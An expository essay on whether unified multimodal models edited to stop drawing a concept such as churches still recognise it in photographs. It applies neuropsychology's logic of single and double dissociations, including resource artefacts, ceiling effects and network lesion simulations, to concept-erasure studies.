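# Can a model still understand a concept it can no longer produce? Testing for a split between recognition and generation

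## The question and the models it is asked about

A unified multimodal model is an AI model that gives text answers to questions about images and also generates images from text. In concept erasure, researchers change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it stops drawing a chosen concept but still draws other things. A model that can no longer draw a concept may still recognise it, so the two abilities need separate tests.

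In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edited Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to stop it from drawing churches. A separate image classifier found a church in every image the model produced from church prompts before the edit, and in 11% of them afterward. Open ground or a neutral background replaced the building. They also measured how well the edited model drew unrelated scenes, but did not report showing it a photograph of a church and asking what it was.

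Suppose someone shows the edited model a photograph of a church and asks what it is. If the model answers "a church", it still has what it needs to name churches, at least in that photograph. The edit may never have touched that ability, or it may only have blocked the path from the word to the picture. "A stone building with a tower" is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the category or only the word for it. Asking what people do inside such a building could help to distinguish the two. The edit taught the model to draw an open field instead of a church, so if the model answers "an open field", the replacement has carried over to recognition. That would suggest that both tasks rely on the same stored knowledge. If the answer is gibberish, the edit may have broken the model, and asking about a photograph of something else, such as a lighthouse, would help to check this.

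The answer matters in practice. A model that must not draw nudity may still need to recognise it, for instance to moderate user uploads. And if an edit only stops a model from drawing a concept, its developer would be wrong to announce that the model no longer has knowledge of it.

### Four routes to one concept

In an understanding task, the model receives an image and responds in text by naming the concept, describing it or answering questions about it. In a generation task, the model receives a text request and produces an image that contains the concept. "Understanding" and "generation" here refer only to measured success rates on these tasks, so a high score doesn't show whether the model understands a concept such as churches in any richer sense.

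There are two other ways to test the same concept. One is to ask the model, in text, what Christians call the building where they gather to worship. A model can answer that from its language training alone. If it fails on photographs but answers this question correctly, the problem is probably in how it reads images, and it still has the knowledge.

In the other route, from image to image, the model completes part of a picture or alters a whole one. For example, it could be given the top third of a church photograph, steeple included, and no text, to see whether it draws the rest of the church. This avoids the word "church", which is useful because Fan and colleagues trained their edit on written prompts that mention the concept. However, *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) reports a limitation: even an unedited model tends to drift toward something neutral when given the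 opening of an unwanted image and an empty prompt. A missing church therefore counts as a loss only if the model supplied one before the edit.

### How one network reads and draws

Most of these models grew out of language models. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a number. In Google's Gemma, "a small dog" becomes 235250, 2301, 5929. The model looks up a vector for each number and passes the vectors through a transformer, a stack of layers called the backbone. Each layer mixes information between positions, a step called attention, and then processes each position on its own. An output head then converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks the next token from those scores.

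The simplest way to add images is to make tokens of them too. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Liquid*, used a tokenizer that divides an image of 512 × 512 pixels into a 32 × 32 grid and describes each cell by one entry from a codebook of 8,192 visual codes. The image becomes 1,024 tokens, and the codes join Gemma's 256,000 text tokens in a single vocabulary. To draw, the model predicts image tokens one after another, each from the request and the tokens so far:

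$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, c)$$

Here c is the text of the request and x_k is the k-th of N image tokens. A decoder then turns the finished grid of tokens into pixels. To answer a question about a photograph, the same network receives the image tokens as input and predicts text tokens. Models that predict each token from the ones before it are called autoregressive.

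Diffusion models instead start from random noise and remove it in steps, adjusting the whole image at every step. In rectified flow, a closely related method, training mixes an image x with noise ε to get t·x + (1 − t)·ε, where t runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. A diffusion decoder is a network of this general kind guided by the internal vectors of another network.

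The two tasks also require different information about an image, since a model can name a church from a compact summary of what is there but needs the colour and grain of the stone to draw one. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports that early designs used one visual representation for both tasks, while later ones increasingly use specialised representations. Many now read photographs with an encoder such as SigLIP, trained on images paired with captions, and draw with one such as a VAE, trained to compress pixels and restore them. Ru and colleagues compared the two kinds of representation inside six models, using 2,084 pairs of images that differ in one small respect (an object, an attribute, a count or a spatial relation). In every model and for every kind of change, the representation used for drawing responded more strongly to the difference. So a model may represent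 a church it sees in a photograph rather differently from one it draws.

### What the designs share

Unified models differ most in how many weights recognition and generation share. This matters because an edit can damage recognition only if it changes something recognition depends on.

| Model | Reads a photograph with | Draws by | Weights both tasks use | Weights only drawing uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
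| Liquid, Chameleon | Codebook tokenizer | Predicting codes from the same codebook | The whole backbone | Little beyond the pixel decoder |
| Janus-Pro | SigLIP encoder | Predicting codes from a codebook of its own | The whole backbone | Image tokenizer, its adaptor, image head |
| BAGEL | SigLIP2 encoder | Rectified flow | The expert that reads text | The generation expert |
| OmniGen2 | Encoder of a vision-language model | A separate diffusion transformer | The vision-language model | The diffusion transformer |

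Liquid shares nearly everything between image understanding and image generation. Its designers took an existing language model, added the image codes to the vocabulary, widened the output head to match and left the rest unchanged. Chameleon, an earlier model, has the same design, but its makers trained it from scratch. If the two tasks help each other in any design, they should in this one, and Wu and colleagues found some sign that they do. When they added 10 million image-generation examples to the training data, Liquid's score on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, rose from 60.7 to 64.5. Part of that gain may come simply from more training, since the larger run had 40 million examples rather than 30 million.

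*Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that keeps a single backbone but uses separate inputs and outputs for recognition and generation. SigLIP encodes photographs, a separate tokenizer with 16,384 codes is used for drawing, and text and image tokens leave through different heads. In the 7-billion-weight version, the backbone is a transformer with 30 layers, and both tasks use all of them. Fan and colleagues made their church edit in the first five layers. The architecture doesn't determine in advance whether the edited model can still name a church, so it is a good model for testing this question.

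BAGEL, from ByteDance, splits the backbone itself. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) copied every trainable weight of a language model to make a second "expert". One expert processes text and the tokens that come from reading a photograph. The other processes only the tokens that carry an image's pixel-level detail for drawing. The model has 14 billion weights, of which 7 billion are active at a time. Tokens processed by one expert can take in information from the other's tokens through attention at every layer, but each expert uses its own attention weights. In a trial with a smaller language model, this arrangement did better than a fully shared transformer, most clearly on generation. Deng and colleagues suggest that the two tasks may push the weights toward different values.

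When BAGEL is asked to draw a church, its understanding expert processes the text of the request, so an edit to that expert could impair both recognition and generation. An edit to the generation expert alone may change the images BAGEL draws, but it does not affect answers to ordinary questions about photographs.

*OmniGen2* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the separation further by putting a diffusion transformer behind a vision-language model, which reads images and text and writes text. The vision-language model answers every question. When it produces a special image token, its final-layer vectors for the text pass to the diffusion transformer, which draws the image. The designers kept the vision-language model frozen for most of the training. Answers never pass through the diffusion transformer, so an edit confined to it cannot change them. *Argus-Unified* (2026) classes designs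 that put a separate diffusion model on top of a vision-language model as loosely coupled and not fully unified, and for the church question OmniGen2 comes close to being two models.

*DiFuse* (2026) reports that models usually use representations from understanding to guide generation, but rarely reuse the intermediate representations of generation for understanding. It should therefore be easier, at least in BAGEL or OmniGen2, to disable drawing alone than recognition alone.

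Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, measured most directly how much sharing matters in practice. They taught four models to draw 19 new concepts in turn, each from six to ten reference images, and then retested the models' understanding. Chameleon's score fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. OmniDiffusion, which shares its backbone just as fully but draws by filling in masked image tokens, lost 2.4 points. Janus-Pro lost almost nothing, and BAGEL lost nothing.

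BAGEL's result was certain in advance, because the training changed only weights that serve generation. The Janus-Pro result is more interesting because the new training went into the shared backbone, as it did in Chameleon, and involved a similar number of trainable weights (37.4 million against 39.9 million). Evidently, changing shared weights for one task does not always harm the other. I would be cautious about applying this to erasure, because Wang and colleagues added concepts and removed none. Their scores also average over broad tasks, such as medical and financial questions, where the loss of a single concept would hardly show. They had only one model of each design, so differences in training data may explain part of the pattern.

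### Which models are current

Chameleon and Liquid date from 2024, and the other models in the table from 2025. Their designs are still in use, though BAGEL's is now somewhat more favoured. In *Prism*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort unified models into bridges between separate backbones (OmniGen2's family), single shared transformers, mixtures of transformer experts like BAGEL, and models that use diffusion for text as well as images. They needed models with public weights that can alternate text and pictures in one output, so they ran their experiments on BAGEL and the newer SenseNova-U1, both mixtures of transformer experts. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) also adopts BAGEL's way of producing output, with text in sequence and each image by flow matching, and describes it as widely used.

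On August 3, 2026, the Chinese company SenseTime released a preview of SenseNova U1.5 Lite, an open model with 8 billion parameters (TechNode, *SenseTime open-sources 8B multimodal model with native 4K image output*, 2026). It keeps the mixture of transformers but drops the fixed image encoder, according to 钟's report for the Chinese technology site IT168, *商汤开源SenseNova U1.5-Lite-Preview* (2026). InternVL-U is a smaller open model, with 4 billion parameters, that adds a specialised image-generation head to an existing multimodal language model (*G²TR*, 2026).

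The best-known systems are closed. *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026) counts GPT-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as unified systems, but outsiders cannot edit their weights, so for now independent researchers have to test the church question on open models. Erasure work has not kept up with the newest of these. Fan and colleagues used Janus-Pro, and a year later Shakibania and colleagues used it again, together with Liquid and Emu3-Gen. Emu3-Gen is a version of Emu3 specialised for producing images, so it is poorly suited to testing recognition.

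## What single and double dissociations allow one to infer

Suppose the edited Janus-Pro can no longer draw a church but still names one in a photograph. This result alone may not show that separate parts of the model recognise and draw churches. Psychologists have argued about this kind of inference for decades, because people with brain damage often lose one ability and keep another. Cognitive neuropsychology, which emerged in the 1960s, uses such cases to work out how the undamaged mind is organised. Neuropsychologists call the damage a lesion, and when a lesion impairs one task but leaves another normal, or much less impaired, they call the pattern a single dissociation. An erasure edit can be treated as a lesion too, and most of the mistakes that neuropsychologists have learned to look for can also occur with edited models.

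### The premises

With the church edit as the lesion, the argument runs as follows.

1. After the edit, the model is much worse at drawing churches.
2. So the edit damaged something that drawing churches depends on.
3. After the edit, the model names churches in photographs as well as it did before.
4. If naming churches depended on the damaged thing, naming would have got worse too.
5. So naming churches does not depend on it, and the two tasks rely on at least partly different things.

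The main problem is the claim that naming would have got worse. Naming might use whatever was damaged but need less of it than drawing does. The photographs might be so easy that even a weakened model names them all correctly. Or the model might get the answer another way, such as by inferring "church" from a cross and rows of pews.

Inferring damage from a failed drawing can also be a mistake. An edit might teach the model to draw a field when given the word "church", while leaving intact everything it needs to draw churches.

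If the model loses both recognition and generation, the two abilities do not necessarily depend on a shared part. Two separate parts of a brain may be so close together that almost any injury to one also damages the other. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), a philosopher's study of the method, gives this as the usual reason for distrusting joint impairments. An edit that changes millions of weights in one layer could likewise damage two separate sets of weights that are close together in that layer.

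### Teuber's second lesion

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955, in a discussion of how lesions of the brain's temporal lobes impair the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber thought that even if such a lesion left discrimination by touch intact, this would not show that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular, because sight might simply be more vulnerable than touch to the same damage.

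He had Karl Lashley's work on rats in mind. Lashley reported in 1930 that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze. A rat could lose as much as 50% and still run a simpler one. The rat may well use the same tissue for both mazes and need more of it for the harder one.

Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with damage in a different place, who shows the opposite pattern. If the first patient performs normally on task I and poorly on task II, the second should perform normally on task II and poorly on task I. He said "conclusive proof" requires this. That was too strong, and by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz had pointed out that the conclusion does not follow logically.

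Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the condition about location because they wanted to learn about components of the mind rather than regions of the brain. The condition is easy to restore for an edited model, since whoever makes the edit can list the weights that changed.

### Classical, strong and trend dissociations

Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* distinguishes three kinds of single dissociation. All three require a comparison with normal performance, which for an edited model is its performance before the edit.

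| Type | Worse task | Better task | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Below normal | Normal | Clear |
| Strong | Below normal | Below normal | Statistically significant |
| Trend | Below normal | Below normal | In the expected direction, but not significant |

Suppose the original model names 98% of churches and draws 96% of those requested. An edited model that scores 98% and 5% shows a classical dissociation. One that scores 70% and 5% shows a strong dissociation, since the edit has clearly hurt naming as well. Scores of 70% and 62% on 50 items each would be only a trend, because chance could easily produce a gap of that size. In *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, Shallice (1991) recommends classical and strong dissociations because they minimise misleading explanations, including differences in how much the tasks demand, differences between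 people before their injuries, and reorganisation afterward.

Calling a score "normal" requires a cutoff, which can exaggerate a small difference. If the cutoff is 90%, a model that scores 91% on one task and 89% on the other counts as normal on the first and impaired on the second, though the two-point gap may mean nothing. Crawford and Garthwaite proposed an extra condition, that the gap between a patient's two scores must be unusual compared with the gaps among healthy people. In the simulations reported in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case*, the conventional criteria often misclassified healthy controls as having a classical dissociation, and the extra condition made this rare. Strong dissociations carry less of this risk. In *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, Crawford and Garthwaite compared two methods of detecting them, and both seldom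 misclassified a healthy control.

*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* goes further and proposes that a dissociation logically requires only a significant gap between the two tasks. That seems right for showing that an edit hurt drawing more than naming. But claiming that the edit spared naming also requires showing that naming performance stayed close to its level before the edit.

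### What has to be true of the damage

Inferring how a normal system is organised from the effects of damage requires assumptions about the system and what damage does to it. The most basic is that the system has distinct parts. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the traditional picture as a set of discrete components joined by pathways, each with a specific function, and adds the assumption that an injury can damage one of them and spare the rest. Alfonso Caramazza set out two further assumptions in 1986.

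Inferences from dissociations to the normal system rely on two assumptions. The first is transparency, which holds that damage can impair or remove components of the normal system but does not build new ones, so whatever remains works as before. Max Coltheart calls this subtractivity. The second is universality, which holds that all undamaged people have the same components. Neuropsychologists need it because they draw conclusions about everyone from a patient whom they usually did not test before the injury.

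The universality assumption is easier to satisfy with an edited network than with a patient. The original weights still exist, so a researcher can test the model on the same photographs and requests before and after the edit. Two different edits can also start from identical copies, so both halves of a double dissociation can come from the same original model. The assumption matters again only when someone generalises from one model to another, and there it is false, because Janus-Pro and BAGEL have different parts.

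Transparency is a much less secure assumption. Unlike a stroke, a trained erasure has an objective, and training of the kind Fan and colleagues used can create responses that the original model never gave. If their edited model called a photograph of a church "an open field", it would be a mistake to treat that answer as the output of a normal model with one part missing. Setting chosen weights to zero is closer to pure subtraction, but the later layers then receive vectors unlike any they received in training and may not work as before.

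Davies points out that a patient may compensate for damage by finding a new way to do an old task using only intact components. This is compatible with subtractivity, but it makes a normal score harder to interpret. A model whose weights stay fixed after the edit cannot relearn. However, if the erasure procedure also trains the model to preserve its other abilities, it may learn a workaround during the edit.

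Caramazza also objected to averaging patients together. Two people with the same diagnosis may have different damage, and their average may describe neither. The same could happen when a researcher runs one erasure method several times from different random starting points. If half the runs ruin naming and half leave it untouched, an average loss of 50% would hide that difference, so it is better to report each run.

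### A single dissociation from one shared resource

The best-known error in interpreting a single dissociation is to mistake a resource artefact for evidence of separate systems. If one task needs more of a shared resource than the other, partial damage to that resource can ruin the first task and leave the second looking healthy. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Few people would infer separate reading systems for the two, since rare words are harder. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives the example of the many people who can walk normally but can hardly run, although both activities use the same legs and lungs.

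An example with invented numbers shows how clean such an artefact can look. Let a model have a single resource r, which both tasks use. It could stand for how precisely the shared backbone represents churches. The intact model has r = 1, and damage lowers r toward 0. Let the success rates be

$$\text{understanding} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-0.3)/0.08}}, \qquad \text{generation} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-0.7)/0.08}}$$

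These are logistic curves, which stay near 0% at first, climb steeply and then level off near 100%. They differ only in where they climb. Understanding reaches 50% at r = 0.3 and generation at r = 0.7.

| Resource left (r) | Understanding | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 78% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 22% | Under 1% |

An edit that halves the resource cuts generation from 98% to 8%, but understanding only from about 100% to 92%. Someone who saw only these four scores might well conclude that the model stores its ability to draw churches separately from its ability to recognise them, even though the model is built so that both abilities use the same resource.

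The example also suggests an easy check: varying the strength of the edit. If production and understanding depend on one resource, understanding should start to fall once the damage is large enough, as it does in the lower rows of the table. If understanding stays flat even under much stronger edits, the single-resource explanation becomes less plausible. The check is imperfect because a stronger edit may also change weights that only understanding uses, in which case understanding would fall for a different reason.

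Drawing is quite plausibly the more demanding task in real models. A model can name a church if it has enough information to tell it from a castle or a barn, but to draw one it has to get the steeple, windows and walls right together. So when an output-side erasure abolishes drawing and spares naming, a resource artefact should be among the first explanations to consider.

### Why the reverse pattern helps

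In the example, understanding is better than generation at every level of damage, so no value of r produces a model that draws churches well but fails to recognise them. A second edit that produced such a model would rule out this explanation.

The argument holds for curves of any shape, provided that having more of the resource never makes a task worse. Suppose two edits leave amounts r₁ and r₂ of the resource. If understanding is better after the first edit than after the second, r₁ must be larger than r₂. If generation is better after the second edit than after the first, r₂ must be larger than r₁. Both cannot be true, so a single resource cannot explain both results.

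The comparison has to be between the two edits on each task. A looser definition of double dissociation requires only that one edit leave understanding better than generation and the other do the reverse. Shallice showed that two tasks relying on a single resource can meet this definition when their performance curves cross. As another invented example, suppose generation equals r and understanding follows a logistic curve that reaches 50% at r = 0.5, with the same steepness as before.

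| | Understanding | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Mild edit (r = 0.75) | 96% | 75% |
| Severe edit (r = 0.30) | 8% | 30% |

The mildly damaged model is better at understanding than at generation, and the severely damaged one is better at generation than at understanding. The severe edit did more harm to both tasks, and different amounts of one kind of damage account for both patterns, even though together they look like a double dissociation. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, make the same point with two hypothetical patients, one working at 75% of capacity and the other at 30%.

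Requiring normal scores does not entirely solve the problem. Davies notes that two patients can show classical dissociations in opposite directions without differing significantly from each other on both tasks. A convincing report therefore needs all four scores, measured on the same items, and a direct comparison of the two edits.

The four scores can show a double dissociation even when the two tasks share every component. For example, a model might have two components, a and b, that both contribute to both tasks. Understanding equals a^0.1 × b, generation equals a × b^0.1, and a and b are both 1 in the intact model. These numbers are also invented. Cutting a to 0.2 leaves understanding at 85% and generation at 20%, and cutting b to 0.2 instead does the reverse. Yet removing either component completely would reduce both scores to zero. The double dissociation shows that more than one thing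 can vary inside this model, but not that either task has a component to itself.

A double dissociation can occur in a system without discrete components. Shallice's example is two patients with blind patches in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the opposite problem. This is a double dissociation, but the visual field is continuous, and it would be odd to say that the brain has one module for 9 degrees and another for 15. Researchers have also obtained double dissociations by damaging artificial networks in which every connection serves both tasks. According to Kadlec and van Rooij, a more demanding pattern called reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes, though these need not be separate modules.

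### Can a double dissociation reveal modules?

Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), argues that, as a general principle, a double dissociation cannot show that two tasks rely on mostly separate machinery. Suppose two tasks share almost all their machinery, except for one tiny component that only the first uses and another that only the second uses. Damage to either component can abolish the task that uses it and leave the other intact, so even an extreme double dissociation is possible between tasks that share nearly everything.

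Chater gives an example from digestion. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Someone who knew nothing of anatomy might infer that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts.

Janus-Pro illustrates the argument. Destroying its image head would leave it unable to draw but still able to answer questions about photographs. If its SigLIP encoder were destroyed instead, it could still draw from text but could no longer read photographs. Together these results would be a perfect double dissociation, even though the model's whole backbone serves both tasks, and they would only confirm what the architecture diagram already shows. Editing a single concept carries a similar but less obvious risk, because the edit might break only the last step between a shared representation of churches and the visual codes for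 drawing them.

The special components need not even be exclusive to one task. In another of Chater's examples, an athlete with blisters from throwing the javelin can still put the shot, and vice versa. Both events use the whole arm and hand and differ only in where they press on the skin.

Back-up strategies can also produce a double dissociation. A right-handed person normally stands and uses their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If that hand is injured, they can pick fruit with the left but cannot write. If their legs are injured, they can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The two tasks normally use the same limbs and differ only in which limb has a substitute. A model asked to choose between "church", "lighthouse" and "barn" has a similar back-up if it can rule out two of the answers, but it has no such list when it has to draw a church.

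These examples all involve systems whose real structure is obvious. Chater and Ganis tried the inference on a system whose structure is less obvious, a small electronic memory circuit of seven logic gates. In one mode the circuit repeats each incoming signal, and in the other it holds on to a single signal and ignores the rest. They damaged it in many ways. Five lesions abolished only repeating, nine abolished only holding, and sixteen abolished both. The circuit has no separate modules for repeating and holding. At a coarser level, one group of gates admits the signal and another stores and outputs it, and both tasks need both groups. An investigator who read the double dissociation in the usual way would infer one module for each task, and so reject the description closest to the truth.

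Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not entail separate modules, but replies that neuropsychologists never needed it to. No science deduces its theories from its data; reaction times, for example, do not entail a theory of the mind. He describes the method as inference to the best explanation. Researchers compare the available theories by how probable they are given all the evidence and how well they explain it, and a double dissociation can be evidence for one theory over another.

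One of his early examples concerns memory. In the 1960s the dominant theory held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, he could repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events, as one would expect if he had lost something that only long-term memory needs. Then Elizabeth Warrington described KF, a patient who could recall only the first of two digits but had normal long-term learning. Shallice told her that this was theoretically impossible. The finding moved opinion toward theories in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store measured by repeating digits. Nobody had proved that such a route existed, but the older theory could not easily explain KF.

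Chater and Davies disagree less about the logic than they first appear to. Chater grants that even one single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it, as in KF's case. He asks that each case be judged on its merits, alongside other evidence, which is roughly what Davies says good practice already does. They differ mainly over how strongly a double dissociation supports a conclusion before that other evidence is considered. For edited models, Chater's caution seems the better starting point, because models contain so many small task-specific components at the input and output. But Davies's approach is a better guide to the next step, which is to ask which explanations a result would count against.

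Some single dissociations are more informative than others. Suppose that, on one theory, drawing and naming use the same knowledge of churches but drawing needs more of it, while on another, the model stores the two abilities separately. Both theories predict that some edits will abolish drawing and spare naming, so observing this does little to decide between them. An edit that abolished naming and spared drawing would be much harder to explain on the shared-knowledge theory, though one would still have to check that the edit had not simply broken the model's ability to interpret photographs.

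### Ceilings and floors

A test that is too easy can hide damage, which is called a ceiling effect. In the first invented example, a model that has lost 40% of its resource still names 98% of churches. A researcher can infer almost nothing from that score about how much the model has lost, because the original was far above the level the test requires. Bates and colleagues warn that healthy people often score near 100% on clinical tests, with very little variation, so researchers don't know how performance would decline under damage.

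Short tests make a decline even harder to detect. At r = 0.5, the invented model has a true success rate of 92% on photographs of churches. It will get all 20 right on a 20-photograph test about one time in five, and the researcher may then report that naming is perfectly intact. Harder items would help, such as partly hidden churches or chapels without steeples. The original model should get a fair number of these wrong, so that a decline can show.

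Floor effects hide differences at the bottom of the scale. Once generation has fallen to 2%, a much more destructive edit can hardly lower it further, so two edits that leave scores near zero may have done very different amounts of damage. A score of zero may also have nothing to do with the concept. Some patients in the study by Bates and colleagues received zeros because they could not be tested on a measure, and the researchers left those cases out of their main analysis because they would have distorted the statistics. Similarly, an edited model that outputs grey noise for every request scores zero on churches, but it would be wrong to count that as the loss of one concept.

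Ceiling and floor effects can together produce a dissociation. If the naming test is very easy and the drawing test is very hard, moderate damage will leave the naming score near the top and push the drawing score to the bottom. Matching the difficulty of the two tests on the original model helps, but is not enough by itself. In the invented example, the original scores of 100% and 98% looked well matched, but the two curves diverged as soon as the damage began.

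### Striking cases and the ones nobody reports

Neuropsychology developed through studies of remarkable individuals such as HM and KF. Bates and colleagues complain that researchers often identify dissociations by eye, from one high score and one low one, without asking how often chance would produce such a pair. The risk of mistaking noise for a dissociation grows with the number of cases a researcher examines. Suppose someone erases 40 concepts from a model, one at a time, and each has a 5% chance of showing an apparent dissociation through noise alone. On average, noise will produce two such cases, and if the results are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. A paper that reported only the clearest of these cases would look persuasive.

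A gap between two abilities is more surprising when they usually go together. If scores for drawing and naming rise and fall together across many edits, even a modest gap is unusual, whereas large gaps are common and mean little if the scores are barely related. Bates and colleagues examined this in patients at a rehabilitation hospital in Rome, with 204 tested for language problems and 146 for neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. They used four pairs of measures with correlations from 0.21 to 0.84. Methods that ignored the correlation missed many dissociated cases, especially where the two measures were closely related, and different methods classified different patients as dissociated.

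Unreliable tests weaken the correlation between recognition and generation scores, which makes false dissociations more likely. This matters for image generation because the same request can produce a good church on one attempt and a poor one on the next. A score based on a handful of images per concept is therefore noisy, and noise in either score can create a gap between the two.

Bates and colleagues recommend judging each case against a large group of patients who were not selected for showing the pattern. The equivalent for erasure is to choose the concepts before making any edits, apply the same procedure to all of them, and publish both scores for each. Readers could then see whether "church" stands out from the other concepts or is merely the most favorable of many similar results.

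## How networks without separate parts can show dissociations

Neuropsychologists can rarely check what they infer from a patient's errors, because nobody knows the brain's structure in enough detail. Checking is easier with an artificial network, so since the late 1970s researchers have built networks, damaged them and asked whether an investigator would infer the right structure from the errors. Most of these simulations compare two kinds of item, such as concrete and abstract words, in a single task. They show how easily damage can produce a dissociation in a network that has no separate part for either kind. An erasure study instead compares two tasks, naming and drawing, on a single concept, so the simulations cannot predict whether naming or drawing will survive an edit.

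### A reading network damaged at two sites

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, sometimes misread a word as another with a similar meaning, such as "ocean" for "river". They usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Another patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern more mildly, reading 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, knew of no other patient who read abstract words better. Still, the two patients form a double dissociation, which might suggest that the brain has separate systems for the two kinds of word.

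In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) obtained both patterns from one network without such systems. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. One layer of 10 intermediate units linked letters to meanings, and another linked meanings to sounds. The network also had "clean-up" units, which exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled an approximate pattern of meaning toward one the network had learned. It learned 40 words, and the concrete ones had more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

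Cutting connections between the letters and the first intermediate layer mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete words. Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that every word uses both sites, but concrete words, which have richer meanings, rely more on the clean-up units, and abstract words rely more on the direct connections from the letters.

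An investigator who knew where each lesion was might work this out. But Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) say in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage at a single site could also produce either pattern. They tested whether this would also happen in a simpler network, in which 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words until they performed about equally well on both. They then made ten copies of each version and cut between 10% and 80% of either the letter-to-meaning connections or the connections among meaning units, giving them 100 simulated patients at each of eight levels of damage.

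Cutting connections between letters and meanings left most of the simulated patients worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, but at every level of damage some were worse at concrete words. Cutting connections among the meaning units produced only deficits on concrete words.

Malharin and colleagues count a double dissociation as soon as one simulated patient falls on each side, even if the gap is small. By Shallice's standards, some of these cases may be no more than trends, and they look like the two ends of a single spread of results. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* similarly interprets the apparent double dissociations of another single-mechanism network as the tails of a bell curve. Someone who saw only one patient from each tail could not distinguish them from a true double dissociation.

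### When single units matter too much

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a network with 8 input units, 16 hidden units (units between input and output) and 8 output units. It had to copy a string of eight 0s and 1s, except that when the first four digits were all the same, it had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the rule and 32 were exceptions. The strongest dissociations they found in a typical network were these:

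| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cutting one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cutting a different input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The whole network handled both the rule and the exceptions, even though the effects of cutting the two connections suggest a separate part for each. Although the network had twice as many hidden units as the task required, a few units and connections affected the output so strongly that losing one caused a dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater say that these units perform no identifiable function on their own.

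They also found that a standard significance test was unreliable on such data. In 10,000 trials with random weights, the network should have done equally badly on both kinds of string, so a chi-squared test should have given p < 0.0001 about once, but it did so 85 times. With a different task, based on parity, they found far fewer differences than expected by chance. This is probably because the test treats every error as independent, but strings of the same kind resemble one another, so one fault can cause many errors together. Fifty photographs of churches also resemble one another, so a test that treats them as 50 independent observations could make a dissociation look more certain than it is.

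The double dissociations disappeared when Bullinaria and Chater studied larger networks, in work they published in 1995. Bullinaria later proposed a way to tell whether a network is large enough. Each output unit adds up the signals it receives and converts the sum into an output between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sum_j w_j a_j, \qquad \text{output} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here a_j is the activity of hidden unit j, and w_j is the weight of its connection to the output unit. If w_j·a_j is large compared with the sum s, removing unit j can change the answer. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same task. Many contributions were larger than the sum with 30 units, but very few were with 100. A contribution can exceed the sum because positive and negative contributions cancel. He concludes that a simulation may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden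 units.

In a large network, cutting connections at random until a fraction α remains shrinks every sum s to roughly α·s. Suppose a correct answer requires an output above 0.9, which means a sum above 2.2. Suppose also that the intact sums are 10 for strings that follow the rule and 4 for exceptions (both numbers are invented). The exceptions fail once α drops below 0.55, and the rule fails only below 0.22. This damage never makes the rule fail first, so it cannot produce a double dissociation. The sums for the rule are larger because, during training, the weight changes for consistent items add up, while those for inconsistent items partly cancel.

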